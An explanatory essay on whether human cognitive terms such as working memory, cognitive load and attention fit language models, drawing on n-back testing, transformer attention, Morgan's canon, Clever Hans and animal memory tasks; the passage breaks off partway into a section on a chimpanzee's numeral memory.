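# When human cognitive terms such as working memory, overload and attention apply to language models

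## Working memory, load and attention in people, and how a language model handles text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers who test these programs often describe the results in words that psychologists developed for people, writing that a model has a working memory of limited capacity, that a cluttered prompt overloads it, or that it runs short of attention. In psychology, each of these words belongs to a theory that also predicts how a person will do on other tasks. Someone with a small working memory, for example, should also find mental arithmetic and long sentences hard. It is an open question whether anything similar follows when a model scores low on the same working memory test.

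Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, a standard memory test and reported a capacity limit much like the human one. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raised two concerns about this interpretation. First, psychologists have good evidence of a capacity limit in people, but nobody can assume that language models have one, or that a human test would measure it if they did. Second, the model may not have understood the task. Experimenters give human participants instructions, demonstrations and practice runs to guard against this, and a confused participant can ask questions. Language models are less likely to signal that they are unsure.

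### What working memory means in psychology

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information for a short time and use or change it while doing a task. For example, a person multiplying 17 by 6 in their head can use it to hold the result of 10 times 6, which is 60, while working out that 7 times 6 is 42, and then add the two.

The best-known account of working memory dates from 1974, when the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked what short-term memory is for. Several of their colleagues had supposed that the store people use to repeat back a phone number also serves as a general workspace for thinking. One neurological patient cast doubt on this, because he could repeat very few spoken items yet showed no obvious general loss of mental ability. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes how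 Baddeley and Hitch imitated his deficit in healthy adults by loading their short-term memory with irrelevant items, and measured the effect on verbal reasoning, prose comprehension and list learning. A load that filled short-term memory to the limit impaired all three, but only moderately, and a load well below the limit did little or no harm. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture on the same history, reports that a load of three letters or digits left both reasoning and comprehension intact.

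Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory has at least two parts, storage and control. If thinking and short-term storage had shared a single store, filling it should have nearly stopped people from reasoning, and it did not. A "phonological loop" stores verbal material, which is lost quickly unless the person silently repeats it, and a separate store holds visual and spatial material. Control comes from a "central executive", a limited supply of attention that directs the work. Critics complained that the executive was little more than a name for a little man inside the head. Hitch and his co-authors accept that the early version was open to this criticism, and they regard the nature of executive control as the main unsolved problem. The division matters for any claim about a machine because a test that requires only repetition measures storage but not control.

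George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed later evidence and argued for a lower figure of three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use at the time. The twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" are too many for most people to hold until they notice that the string consists of four chunks, FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

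Cowan's figure holds only when people are prevented from grouping or rehearsing the items. Researchers often prevent silent rehearsal by having participants repeat a single irrelevant word throughout the task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work in which participants tested this way recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list. Without such precautions, the number varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. A claim that a model has "the human limit" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the material and test conditions.

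Psychologists also disagree about why people lose items. Some think the memory trace decays with time, while others think other material interferes with recall. Interference is proactive when earlier material disrupts the recall of later material, as when last year's password comes to mind instead of the current one, and retroactive when later material disrupts the recall of earlier material. Cowan considers the choice between decay and interference nearly impossible to settle, since whatever looks like decay could be interference from other items. Hitch and colleagues, whose original model assumed decay, accept that later findings have challenged it. The distinction has some relevance to language models, because letters in a computer's input do not fade, but one letter may still interfere with the use of another.

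### Three families of test

Most tests of working memory in people belong to one of three families. In a *simple span* task, the participant hears or sees a list and repeats it. Typical adults manage about seven digits forwards and about five backwards, according to the human norms collected for comparison with language models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026). Because the backward version requires some rearranging, many psychologists treat it as a measure of working memory and the forward version as a measure of storage alone.

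A *complex span* task puts other work between the items to be remembered. In operation span, a participant might see "(4 × 2) − 3 = 5? LAMP", judge whether the equation is correct, and remember the word. After several such pairs, the participant tries to recall the words in order. Reading span works the same way, with sentences in place of equations. Redick and Lindsey (2013), in *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory*, note that researchers usually score only the recall, and that these scores correlate with reasoning, reading comprehension and achievement in mathematics.

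The third family is the *n-back* task, which Gong, Wan and Wang gave to ChatGPT. Participants see items one by one and say whether each matches the item n places earlier. In a 3-back task, the second T in T–K–W–T is a match. A person has to remember the last three letters in order and, with each new letter, drop the oldest and shift the rest. In *Exploring the n-back task*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the task into updating, maintenance and the control of attention. People find the task harder as n increases. In the comparison by de Langis and colleagues, human accuracy averages roughly 98% at 1-back, 91% at 2-back and 75% at 3-back.

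Cowan's review leaves the n-back task out of the evidence for the four-chunk limit because the constant updating may itself use up capacity, so that the score reflects both storage and processing. This would explain why people find the task hard at n = 3, although they can normally hold more than three items. A collapse at 3-back therefore may not mean that a store has room for only three items.

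The kinds of errors people make in the task are often more informative than the total. Some sequences contain *lures*, items that repeat the current one at a nearby but wrong distance. In a 3-back task, the second K of T–K–W–K is a lure because the earlier K is two places back. A participant who answers from a vague sense of having just seen a K will wrongly say "match". Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007), in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, inserted lures into 2-back and 3-back sequences and found that they drew more false alarms than ordinary non-matching letters. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, points out that such an error shows that the participant retained some memory of the letter but lost track of its position. Someone who had forgotten the letter altogether would have no particular reason to mistake a lure for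 a match.

### Scoring with d′

Plain accuracy is a poor score for the n-back task, because most items are not matches. Gong, Wan and Wang used runs of 24 letters with 8 matches and 16 non-matches. A participant who paid no heed to the letters and said "match" at random one time in ten would be right on about 63% of them. Researchers therefore prefer a measure of *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well the responses separate matches from non-matches, whatever the participant's general readiness to say "match". The formula is

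d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true matches that the participant calls matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches they call matches. The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below.

A participant with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.68, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. With 69% hits and 31% false alarms, the z values are roughly 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is about 1. A more cautious participant with 50% hits and 16% false alarms also has a d′ of about 1. They say "match" less often but tell the two kinds of item apart equally well. The random responder above has equal rates of hits and false alarms, so their d′ is 0. At rates of exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers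 apply one of several corrections. Studies may use different corrections, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their d′ values.

Gong and colleagues (2023) defined a model's capacity as the n at which its d′ falls to around 1. They chose this cut-off because the task is generally difficult. A stricter cut-off could have produced a smaller capacity from the same answers.

### A capacity and a score on a test of it

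Working memory is a *construct*, a capacity that psychologists can't observe directly and so infer from behaviour on tests. In *A task is a task is a task*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014) explain that a score on any one test reflects the construct itself, factors specific to that family of tests, factors specific to the particular version, and measurement error. For example, someone may do well at counting span because they count quickly, or do badly at a task that involves sums because they are out of practice at arithmetic.

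Research on the n-back task shows that a person's score on one test can be a poor guide to the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists use both n-back and complex span tasks to test working memory, but when Redick and Lindsey pooled 20 samples, they found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the two. They concluded that researchers cannot use them interchangeably. Schmiedek and colleagues replied that a weak correlation between two single tests does not refute a shared construct, because the peculiarities of each test can obscure it. They gave nine tasks to 101 younger and 103 older adults. Among the younger adults, reading span and a numerical n-back task correlated at only 0.09. Yet the data were consistent with a statistical model in which all the test families share one general working memory factor, and that factor accounted for 71% of the differences in reasoning among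 the younger adults.

The two papers disagree about how good a test the n-back task is, but on either view a single n-back score is weak evidence about working memory. This is true even for people, for whom the construct is well established and who seldom have trouble with the instructions, so it must be at least as true for a language model.

### Cognitive load and selective attention

*Cognitive load* is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in the 1980s, separates *intrinsic* load, which comes from the problem itself, from *extraneous* load, which comes from how the problem is presented. In examples from Gupta, Liu and Zou's *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), solving a long multi-step problem has a higher intrinsic load than adding two numbers, and burying a clear question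 in irrelevant text adds extraneous load. A person is overloaded when a task demands more than their working memory can handle, so "overload" presupposes a capacity limit.

*Selective attention*, in people and animals, means favouring some information over competing information. Psychologists measure it with tests such as the flanker task, in which a participant reports the middle letter of a row like H H S H H and must ignore the others. Working memory also depends on selective attention, since a person doing the n-back task must pick out one earlier item and suppress the rest.

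### From text to the next word

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model takes a sequence of tokens as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. GPT-3.5 in early 2023 had a window of about 4,000 tokens. An n-back run of 24 letters takes up a few hundred tokens, so the whole test fits in the window.

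Nearly all the models discussed here are *transformers*, a design from 2017. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each position in the text has one running vector, which engineers call the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. By the last layer, the vector at the final position contains the information needed to predict the next token.

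Information moves between positions through *attention heads*, of which each layer has several. Take a head at work on the current position. From the running vector there it computes a *query*, and from the vector at every position up to and including the current one it computes a *key* and a *value*. The query, loosely speaking, encodes what would be relevant, the key what a position has to offer, and the value what that position will pass on. The head multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score s for each position (in practice it also divides by a constant to keep the scores in a reasonable range). A function with the name *softmax* turns the scores into *attention weights*:

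weight of position j = exp(s_j) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_t)]

Here t is the current position and exp is the exponential function. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products, applies one more transformation and writes the result into the current position's running vector. Between these steps, each layer also processes every position separately.

With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 4, its weight rises to 0.936 and the other two fall to 0.047 and 0.017, although their scores have not changed. The weights always sum to one, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. In a long text, a relevant position therefore gets less weight unless its score exceeds the others by a wider margin.

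### Attention weights and attention

In the mid-2010s, engineers borrowed the word "attention" for a technique that let a translation program weight some words of the source sentence more than others, and the transformer inherited the name. A transformer's attention weights and a person's selective attention both favour some information over the rest. But psychologists infer selective attention from behaviour, such as slower answers when the letters beside a target conflict with it, whereas the weights are numbers that anyone with access to the model can print out. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it has 1,024 separate sets of weights for every token, and different heads may favour quite different positions.

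The weights sum to one, which is also a matter of arithmetic. This is true for easy and hard tasks, and even for a model that answers everything correctly. Only evidence about a model's behaviour can show whether it has a limited supply of anything that could be called attention in the psychological sense.

### What stays in view

In an n-back task, a human participant sees each letter briefly, often for about half a second, and must then remember it. In the usual test of a language model, every letter so far remains in the context window, and the attention heads can draw on it at every step. De Langis and colleagues likewise say that people struggle with these tasks because the stimuli vanish, decay and suffer interference, while a transformer has no sensory decay and can reproduce long sequences from its input. The nearest human equivalent would be an n-back task in which the participant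 could read a running transcript of the letters.

A model can lose access to earlier text when the text exceeds the context window, when a chat program shortens or summarises old turns, or when an experimenter deletes material. A model may also need a result that appears nowhere in its input. Hu and Lewis give the example of a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". To answer in a single pass, the model has to identify John Lennon in some layer and use that result in a later one to get to Yoko Ono. Something inside the model has to carry the intermediate result for a few layers.

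*Written steps* remove even this demand. They are intermediate results that a model writes before its answer, in the reply or in a separate reasoning trace. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input for every later token, so the model no longer has to find and use it within one pass. Written steps are like pencil and paper for a person, which a psychologist would not allow in a span test. De Langis and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces might in theory even take over the role of the central executive, by selecting and working on the relevant information.

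By the standards psychologists apply to people, then, the usual n-back test is a weak measure of a language model's working memory capacity. Cowan excludes from estimates of capacity any procedure in which the display stays visible during recall, because participants can then refill their memory from it. Dongyu Gong, the first author of the 2023 study, has since argued in the 2026 paper that a model forgets nothing in its input, so any limit must arise when it retrieves an earlier item and uses it to decide. Such a limit would be real, but it would not be a limit on how much the model can store.

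Although Hu and Lewis have doubts about the ChatGPT result, they argue that the concept of working memory can extend to transformers, because almost any task produces partial results that have to remain accessible, and because matching queries to keys resembles theories of how people retrieve earlier words while reading a sentence. Gong and colleagues in 2023 defined a language model's working memory as an emergent ability to selectively maintain and manipulate information for ongoing cognitive processes. This definition doesn't require the original stimulus to be out of sight, which makes the term much easier to apply to a model but also removes the condition that makes these tests hard for people.

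## The rules for crediting animals with mental capacities

People can agree on a definition of working memory and still disagree about what evidence would show that a particular creature has it. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds and behaviour of different species, have argued about such evidence since the late nineteenth century. They have credited animals with abilities the animals lacked and denied them abilities they had, and most of the field's rules are a response to one of these errors.

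### Morgan's canon

In the 1880s George Romanes, a protégé of Charles Darwin, set out to document the continuity between animal and human minds. His evidence was mostly anecdotes about clever animals. In one, an orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key, and the witness wrote that the animal had recognised what stood in its way. As Fitzpatrick and Goodrich recount in *Building a science of animal minds*, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan objected that the witness had seen the untying but had only inferred the recognition. Another witness might have inferred something else.

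Morgan at first doubted that a science of animal minds was possible. He became more hopeful in the early 1890s, after raising newly hatched chicks and watching how their behaviour developed. Earlier observers had thought accurate pecking was purely instinctive. Morgan found that the chicks had to refine their aim, and that they had to taste nasty caterpillars before they learned to avoid them.

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan laid down the rule, now known as *Morgan's canon*, that a psychologist may not explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if a faculty "which stands lower in the psychological scale" could also explain it.

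Morgan's best-known example is his fox terrier, Tony, who could let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down a low wall, looking out between the railings in different places, until his head happened to lift the latch. He then withdrew his head and began to look out somewhere else before he noticed that the gate was opening. He took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right place, when a dog that understood the latch should have needed far fewer. A visitor who saw only the finished habit might well have concluded that Tony did understand it.

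Morgan defended the canon with an argument from evolution. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so a species may have the lower ones without the higher, and a psychologist needs good reasons before assuming that it has both. People often take the canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation, but Morgan rejected simplicity as a defence of it. He thought that "the dog reasoned it out" was often the simpler account, and he replied that a sudden rift in the earth's crust would also be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than ages of erosion. Later users often leave out a qualification he added in the 1903 edition, that the canon does not rule out a higher explanation of a particular act if there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

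Morgan was less clear about what to conclude when a lower explanation is available. One could conclude that the animal lacks the higher faculty, or only that nobody has yet shown the animal has it. The entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the first, stronger conclusion to him. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich find passages supporting each conclusion, and they think Morgan mainly wanted people to do experiments instead of settling the matter by reasoning alone. The difference matters for language models because "this test does not show that the model has a working memory" is a much weaker claim than "the model has no working memory".

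### Clever Hans

A German horse named Hans soon became the most famous example of a mistaken attribution. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and Hans seemed able to add, spell, name musical notes and work out dates. He also answered questions from other people, which made a deliberate trick by von Osten less likely. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes the experiments he and his colleagues began in 1904 to find out what the horse was doing.

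Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he held up numeral cards that only the horse could see, and alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the number. If Hans failed only when the questioner didn't know the number, tiredness or a bad mood could not be the reason. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem with the answer known.

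| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans evidently depended on something that the questioner did. Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans answered 89% of the questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders had been much less informative, because in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans was peering round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten had counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see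 the questioner to answer correctly.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did this without knowing it. Pfungst could make the horse fail by suppressing these movements and get any answer he liked by making them on purpose.

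This last step makes the case much stronger than a list of failures would have. Had Pfungst stopped after the first experiment, von Osten could have replied that the new procedure confused the horse. But Pfungst's rival explanation predicted when Hans would be right or wrong, and Pfungst could use it to control the answers. Hans did have an unusual ability, which was to detect movements that most human observers missed.

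### Association as the rival explanation

The standard alternative explanation for most claims about animal minds is *associative learning*, in which experience strengthens or weakens a link between two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes two common forms. In classical conditioning, an animal links two stimuli, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action make the animal more or less likely to repeat it. For example, a cat shut in a puzzle box claws about until it opens the door by accident, and over many trials it gradually stops making the movements that don't help.

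An associative explanation and a more ambitious one often predict the same behaviour. For example, Morgan spent several days throwing a rubber ball for Tony at the left-hand side of a corner where two surfaces met at a right angle. Tony chased the ball closely at first, but by the fourth day he reliably took a short cut to the left and met it after the rebound. He may have seen from the direction of the throw where the ball would end up, or he may simply have learned that running left at this spot gets the ball.

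On the fifth day Morgan threw the ball at the right-hand side of the corner, so that it rebounded the other way. A dog that judged the rebound from the throw should have gone right, but Tony went left, as a dog with a learned habit would, and did not find the ball for eleven minutes. Three repetitions gave similar results. After some days of throws to the right, Tony learned a short cut on that side, and when Morgan went back to throwing to the left, Tony still ran to the right. He never learned to connect the direction of the throw with the direction of the rebound.

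The experiment involved one dog and a handful of critical throws, so it provides little evidence about dogs in general. It is still a good model of a control, because Morgan created a situation in which the two explanations predicted different behaviour. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson later made the general point that identifying the mental state behind an action requires knowing what the animal would have done if the circumstances had differed in specified ways.

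Associative explanations can also be too easy to give. Morgan discussed a report of a terrier that used to chase a rabbit along a curved shrubbery until the rabbit escaped into a drain. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit there. The person who reported this thought the dog had worked out that a chord is shorter than its arc. Morgan replied that the sight of the rabbit had come to suggest the drain. But the philosopher L. T. Hobhouse objected that the dog wanted the rabbit rather than the drain, so it must have expected the rabbit to arrive there, and such an expectation is already a judgment. Morgan answered that he had meant just such an expectation, which makes it hard to say what the two men still disagreed about.

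The same difficulty persists in modern research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers can often find an associative explanation after the fact for data that seemed to show causal reasoning, and some associative models are now sophisticated enough to capture standard examples of cognition. The philosopher Mike Dacey regards "association" as a highly abstract filler term that could describe many different mechanisms. If he is right, an animal may both learn by association and reason. Calling its behavior "only association" would then explain little without specifying what the animal associates with what, and what it will do as a result.

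### What "lower" and "simpler" might mean

Morgan's canon still strongly influences the field despite published critiques, as Fitzpatrick notes in *Against Morgan's Canon*. Much of the criticism concerns the word "lower". According to Marta Halina's 2026 entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most people now read "lower" as "simpler", but they mean different things by this. The simpler hypothesis may be the one with the fewest kinds of mental process, or the one that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Other researchers rank the processes themselves, placing associative learning below imagination or an understanding of other minds. A process could also count as simpler because it needs less computation.

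These standards can give opposite answers. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and humans understand causes. If chimpanzees do too, the ability may have evolved once, in a common ancestor, which requires fewer evolutionary changes than some alternatives. But this explanation credits chimpanzees with one more kind of process than an explanation based on association alone. The amount of computation is not a clearer guide, because a child who has memorised the multiplication table does less work for each answer than a child who calculates, but has to store far more facts.

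Researchers disagree about whether chimpanzees know what others see and want. One explanation of the experimental results is that chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. The other is that they follow learned rules about behaviour, such as "avoid food that a dominant animal is facing". Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued in 2006 that the second account, which looks like the lower explanation, needs a separate rule for each result, while a single capacity covers them all. Other critics added that supporters of the rules could "predict" a new finding only after hearing about it.

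The philosopher Elliott Sober concludes that simpler hypotheses are not in general more likely to be true. Preferring the simpler one makes sense only given background assumptions about the particular case. A doctor can reasonably explain two symptoms by one disease if the disease is common and usually causes both, but not if it is extremely rare. Simon Fitzpatrick goes further and rejects the canon as a "blanket bias" towards lower explanations. He thinks researchers should accept whichever explanation the evidence supports best, and if it supports neither, say so and run another experiment.

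Defenders of associative explanations sometimes make a better argument. Almost every animal tested can learn by association, so it is reasonable to expect that the next species can too. Irina Mikhalevich warns that this reasoning can become circular. If researchers credit association whenever the data fit both an associative explanation and a cognitive one, association will look more widespread than the evidence warrants, and they will then cite that apparent prevalence as a reason to prefer it again.

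### Is "no higher capacity" the null hypothesis?

Scientists often call the explanation that relies on lower mental capacities the "null hypothesis", to be kept until the data overturn it. Critics reply that the term makes this default seem statistically justified when it isn't.

Crows in some places drop nuts onto roads, and a researcher might want to know whether they do so more often when a car is approaching. The statistical null hypothesis is that cars make no difference, and that any difference in the counts comes from other factors, such as the time of day or the distance to the nearest nut tree. The researcher can calculate how large a difference these factors would usually produce, and reject the null if the observed difference is much larger. As William Bausman and Marta Halina argued in 2018, the null's special status depends on these methods of experimental design and statistical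 inference.

"Crows do not understand what cars do to nuts" is a different kind of hypothesis because it does not specify how often a crow should drop a nut, so there is no test statistic and no threshold for rejecting it. Both it and its opposite are substantive claims about how crows work. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss therefore say sceptics must explain why the absence of a capacity should be the null, when its presence could serve equally well. Dacey likewise rejects treating any one model of animal minds as the default. All of them ask for reasons to prefer one hypothesis over the other, such as better predictions or independent evidence that the animal has the process in question.

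Failing to reject even a proper statistical null does not show that it is true, since the experiment may have been too small or too poorly designed to detect a real effect. A sceptic who treats "no working memory" as the null therefore can't cite a failure to reject it as proof that working memory is absent.

### Why some still want a bias

The best defence of the canon is that it may correct a bias in the people who apply it. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of three flat shapes moving about. Almost everyone described it in human terms, with the shapes chasing or fighting one another. Later studies have confirmed that people readily see minds behind behaviour and behind cues as slight as a pair of eyes. Morgan had already noticed that naturalists who claimed to explain an animal's actions "in the most natural manner" explained them just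 as they would a neighbour's. If observers are so strongly inclined to see minds, a rule that favours lower explanations may improve their conclusions on average, even if those explanations are no more likely to be true in themselves.

Critics of the canon accept that this bias exists but doubt that a ban is the right remedy. Dacey prefers methods that counter implicit bias directly, such as asking researchers to imagine an insect behaving intelligently. Cameron Buckner describes a second bias, in which people measure animals against an inflated picture of human intelligence. Sara Shettleworth, who is generally sympathetic to lower explanations, notes that simple and unconscious processes also explain much of human behaviour. A fair comparison therefore needs actual human results on the same test. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* suggests, more unusually, that the field does best when researchers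 with opposite biases compete.

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's evolutionary argument, which philosophers have generally considered fatally flawed. Their defence is unexpected because Sober's earlier work did much to discredit the canon as a principle of simplicity.

A more modest version of the canon avoids most of these objections. Halina's entry suggests applying it case by case, where researchers already know that a species has the simpler capacity. If an animal is known to learn by association, and association would produce the behaviour, the experimenter should rule it out before crediting the animal with a more complex capacity. The preference for the simpler explanation then rests on evidence about that animal, and doesn't extend to "simple" mechanisms that are only speculative.

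### The opposite error

Pfungst also tested the horse's memory. Someone told Hans a number or a day of the week while the questioner was away, and the questioner then came back and asked for it. Hans got 2 of 10 right, and Pfungst concluded that Hans was incapable of the feats of memory his admirers had claimed. That conclusion was correct, but the test is weak evidence of how long a horse can remember something, because Hans had never learned to connect spoken numbers with taps and would have failed however good his memory was.

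Researchers have drawn a wrong conclusion about dogs for a related reason. *Object permanence* is the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In one difficult test of it, the experimenter puts a reward into a small container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see into, leaves the reward there, and then shows the dog the empty container. To find the reward, the dog has to infer where it was left. Dogs did badly, and researchers in early studies concluded that they lacked object permanence.

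Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz report in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025) that later research found the moving container had distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Other tasks, with several independent measures, now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. The first studies had measured both the ability to track a hidden object and the ability to ignore a conspicuous one. Psychologists call the second an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure.

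A strict follower of the canon would have had no reason to question the early conclusion, since it credited dogs with less. Some researchers found the error because they suspected the test, worked out what else might have caused the failures, and checked. Pfungst used the same procedure to explain the horse's successes.

### From animals to AI

Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to apply both lessons to AI. Their example of an unfair failure is arithmetic with large numbers, which language models often got wrong. The errors suggested that the models could not reason about quantities, but at least some came from how the question was presented. A model receives a number as tokens, each of which may cover several digits. If the software cuts 1234567 into groups of three from the left, the model gets 123, 456 and 7. If it cuts from the right, as people do when they add commas, the model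 gets 1, 234 and 567, and the groups in two numbers of different lengths line up by place value. In a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that cutting from the right greatly improved the models' arithmetic.

Their example of undeserved credit is image recognition. Neural networks learned to name the objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, and some researchers inferred that the networks recognised objects as people do. Then other researchers changed the images in ways no person could see, and the networks' accuracy collapsed. The networks had relied largely on superficial features such as textures. They could still classify ordinary photographs, but the collapse refutes the claim that they did it in a human way.

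The 2023 n-back result for ChatGPT could understate the model's working memory, because the model may have misunderstood the instructions, or overstate it, because every letter was still in its input.

Some of the reasoning about animals does not carry over to language models. Morgan could argue from evolution because dogs and people share ancestors and have similar brains, but he refused to draw firm conclusions about insects, whose nervous systems are built on a different plan. Language models are even less like us in this respect, so we cannot choose between explanations of their behaviour by asking which process is evolutionarily older or found in most species. People are probably more prone to over-attribute mental capacities to a system that writes fluent English than to three shapes in a film. The common objection that a model is "just" predicting the next token needs the same scrutiny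 as "just association", because it too has to yield a prediction about what the model will get wrong.

It may also turn out that neither verdict fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that AI will sometimes call for new concepts instead of ones borrowed from psychology. But researchers can only find that out by first testing the borrowed ones properly. The history of animal research suggests putting these questions to any claim that a language model has, or lacks, a human capacity:

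1. What exactly is the claim? Doing well on a task, having a capacity, and having it in the way people do are different things.
2. Did the model understand the task, or could something incidental have caused it to fail?
3. Could it have succeeded without the capacity, for instance because the answer was available in some other way?
4. Do its errors fit the capacity better than they fit a rival explanation that made its predictions in advance? (Researchers on animals call tests of this kind *signature tests*.)
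5. Do other tests of the same capacity, with different incidental demands, give the same answer?
6. What independent evidence is there about the processes inside the model?

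## How researchers tested working memory in animals

Researchers can't ask a monkey to keep a picture in mind, so they try to design tasks that an animal can solve only by remembering. In *delayed matching*, the animal sees a sample, such as a picture on a touchscreen, which then disappears for several seconds. When the sample reappears with one or more other pictures, the animal gets food for touching the sample. In the related *delayed response* task, the animal watches the experimenter hide food in one of several places and must wait before searching. Hunter's *The delayed reaction in animals and children* (1913) is an early work on such delays.

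An animal that regularly chooses correctly after a delay must have retained something, but it may not have used working memory. A person can keep a phone number in mind by silently repeating it, and can also recognise an old classmate they haven't thought about for years. Both use memory, but only repeating the number involves holding information for a task.

### Passing without working memory

In delayed matching, the correct picture reappears on the screen when the animal chooses. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* explains that the animal can therefore pick whichever picture looks familiar. Familiarity does not help in the delayed response task, because nothing the animal sees when choosing indicates where the food is.

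Researchers can make familiarity useless in delayed matching by reusing a few pictures throughout the session. If a monkey has seen four pictures dozens of times that morning, they all look familiar, and it has to remember which one was the latest sample. Basile (2013), in *Recollection and familiarity in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, thought such a small set probably requires active working memory.

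Another control is to distract the animal with a second task. Basile and Hampton (2012), in *Dissociation of active working memory and passive recognition in rhesus monkeys*, argued that monkeys actively control their memory for familiar images. According to the summary in *Similar time course of fast familiarity and slow recollection processes*, a second task made the monkeys worse at recognising familiar pictures but not new ones. One would expect this if the monkeys had to work at remembering the familiar pictures but could recognise the new ones passively. This is better evidence than a general drop in scores, which might mean only that the second task confused the animals. However, the familiar pictures may have made a harder test, and distraction may harm performance on any hard test.

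In a common version of the delay task, a rat presses one of two levers, waits, and must then press the other one. Rats can do this without holding the answer in memory, by facing the correct lever during the delay. *Trial-unique, delayed nonmatching-to-location (TUNL)* describes a touchscreen task designed to prevent this. It uses many locations in a session, so the rat cannot know during the sample phase, before the delay, which location will be correct later. To check whether the design worked, the experimenters filmed rats under conditions that should have encouraged such tricks, with a six-second delay and widely separated locations. They identified 18 behaviours that might have helped, of which only two had a significant benefit.

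Even a well-controlled delay task may measure only storage, without manipulation. *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research* classes this as short-term rather than working memory. Researchers can add manipulation by moving the hiding place. In a task from *Chimpanzees' working memory is not affected by the presence and activity of zoo visitors*, the experimenter hid a grape in one of four corner boxes on a grid. During an eight-second wait, the grid stayed still or turned by 90 or 180 degrees. To find the grape after a turn, the chimpanzee had to remember its old location and work out the new one.

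### The chimpanzee who outdid the students

The best-known claim about working memory in an animal concerns Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In 2004, Inoue and Matsuzawa began teaching three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007). About a year later, they made the task depend on memory by covering the remaining numerals with white squares as soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest one. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid.

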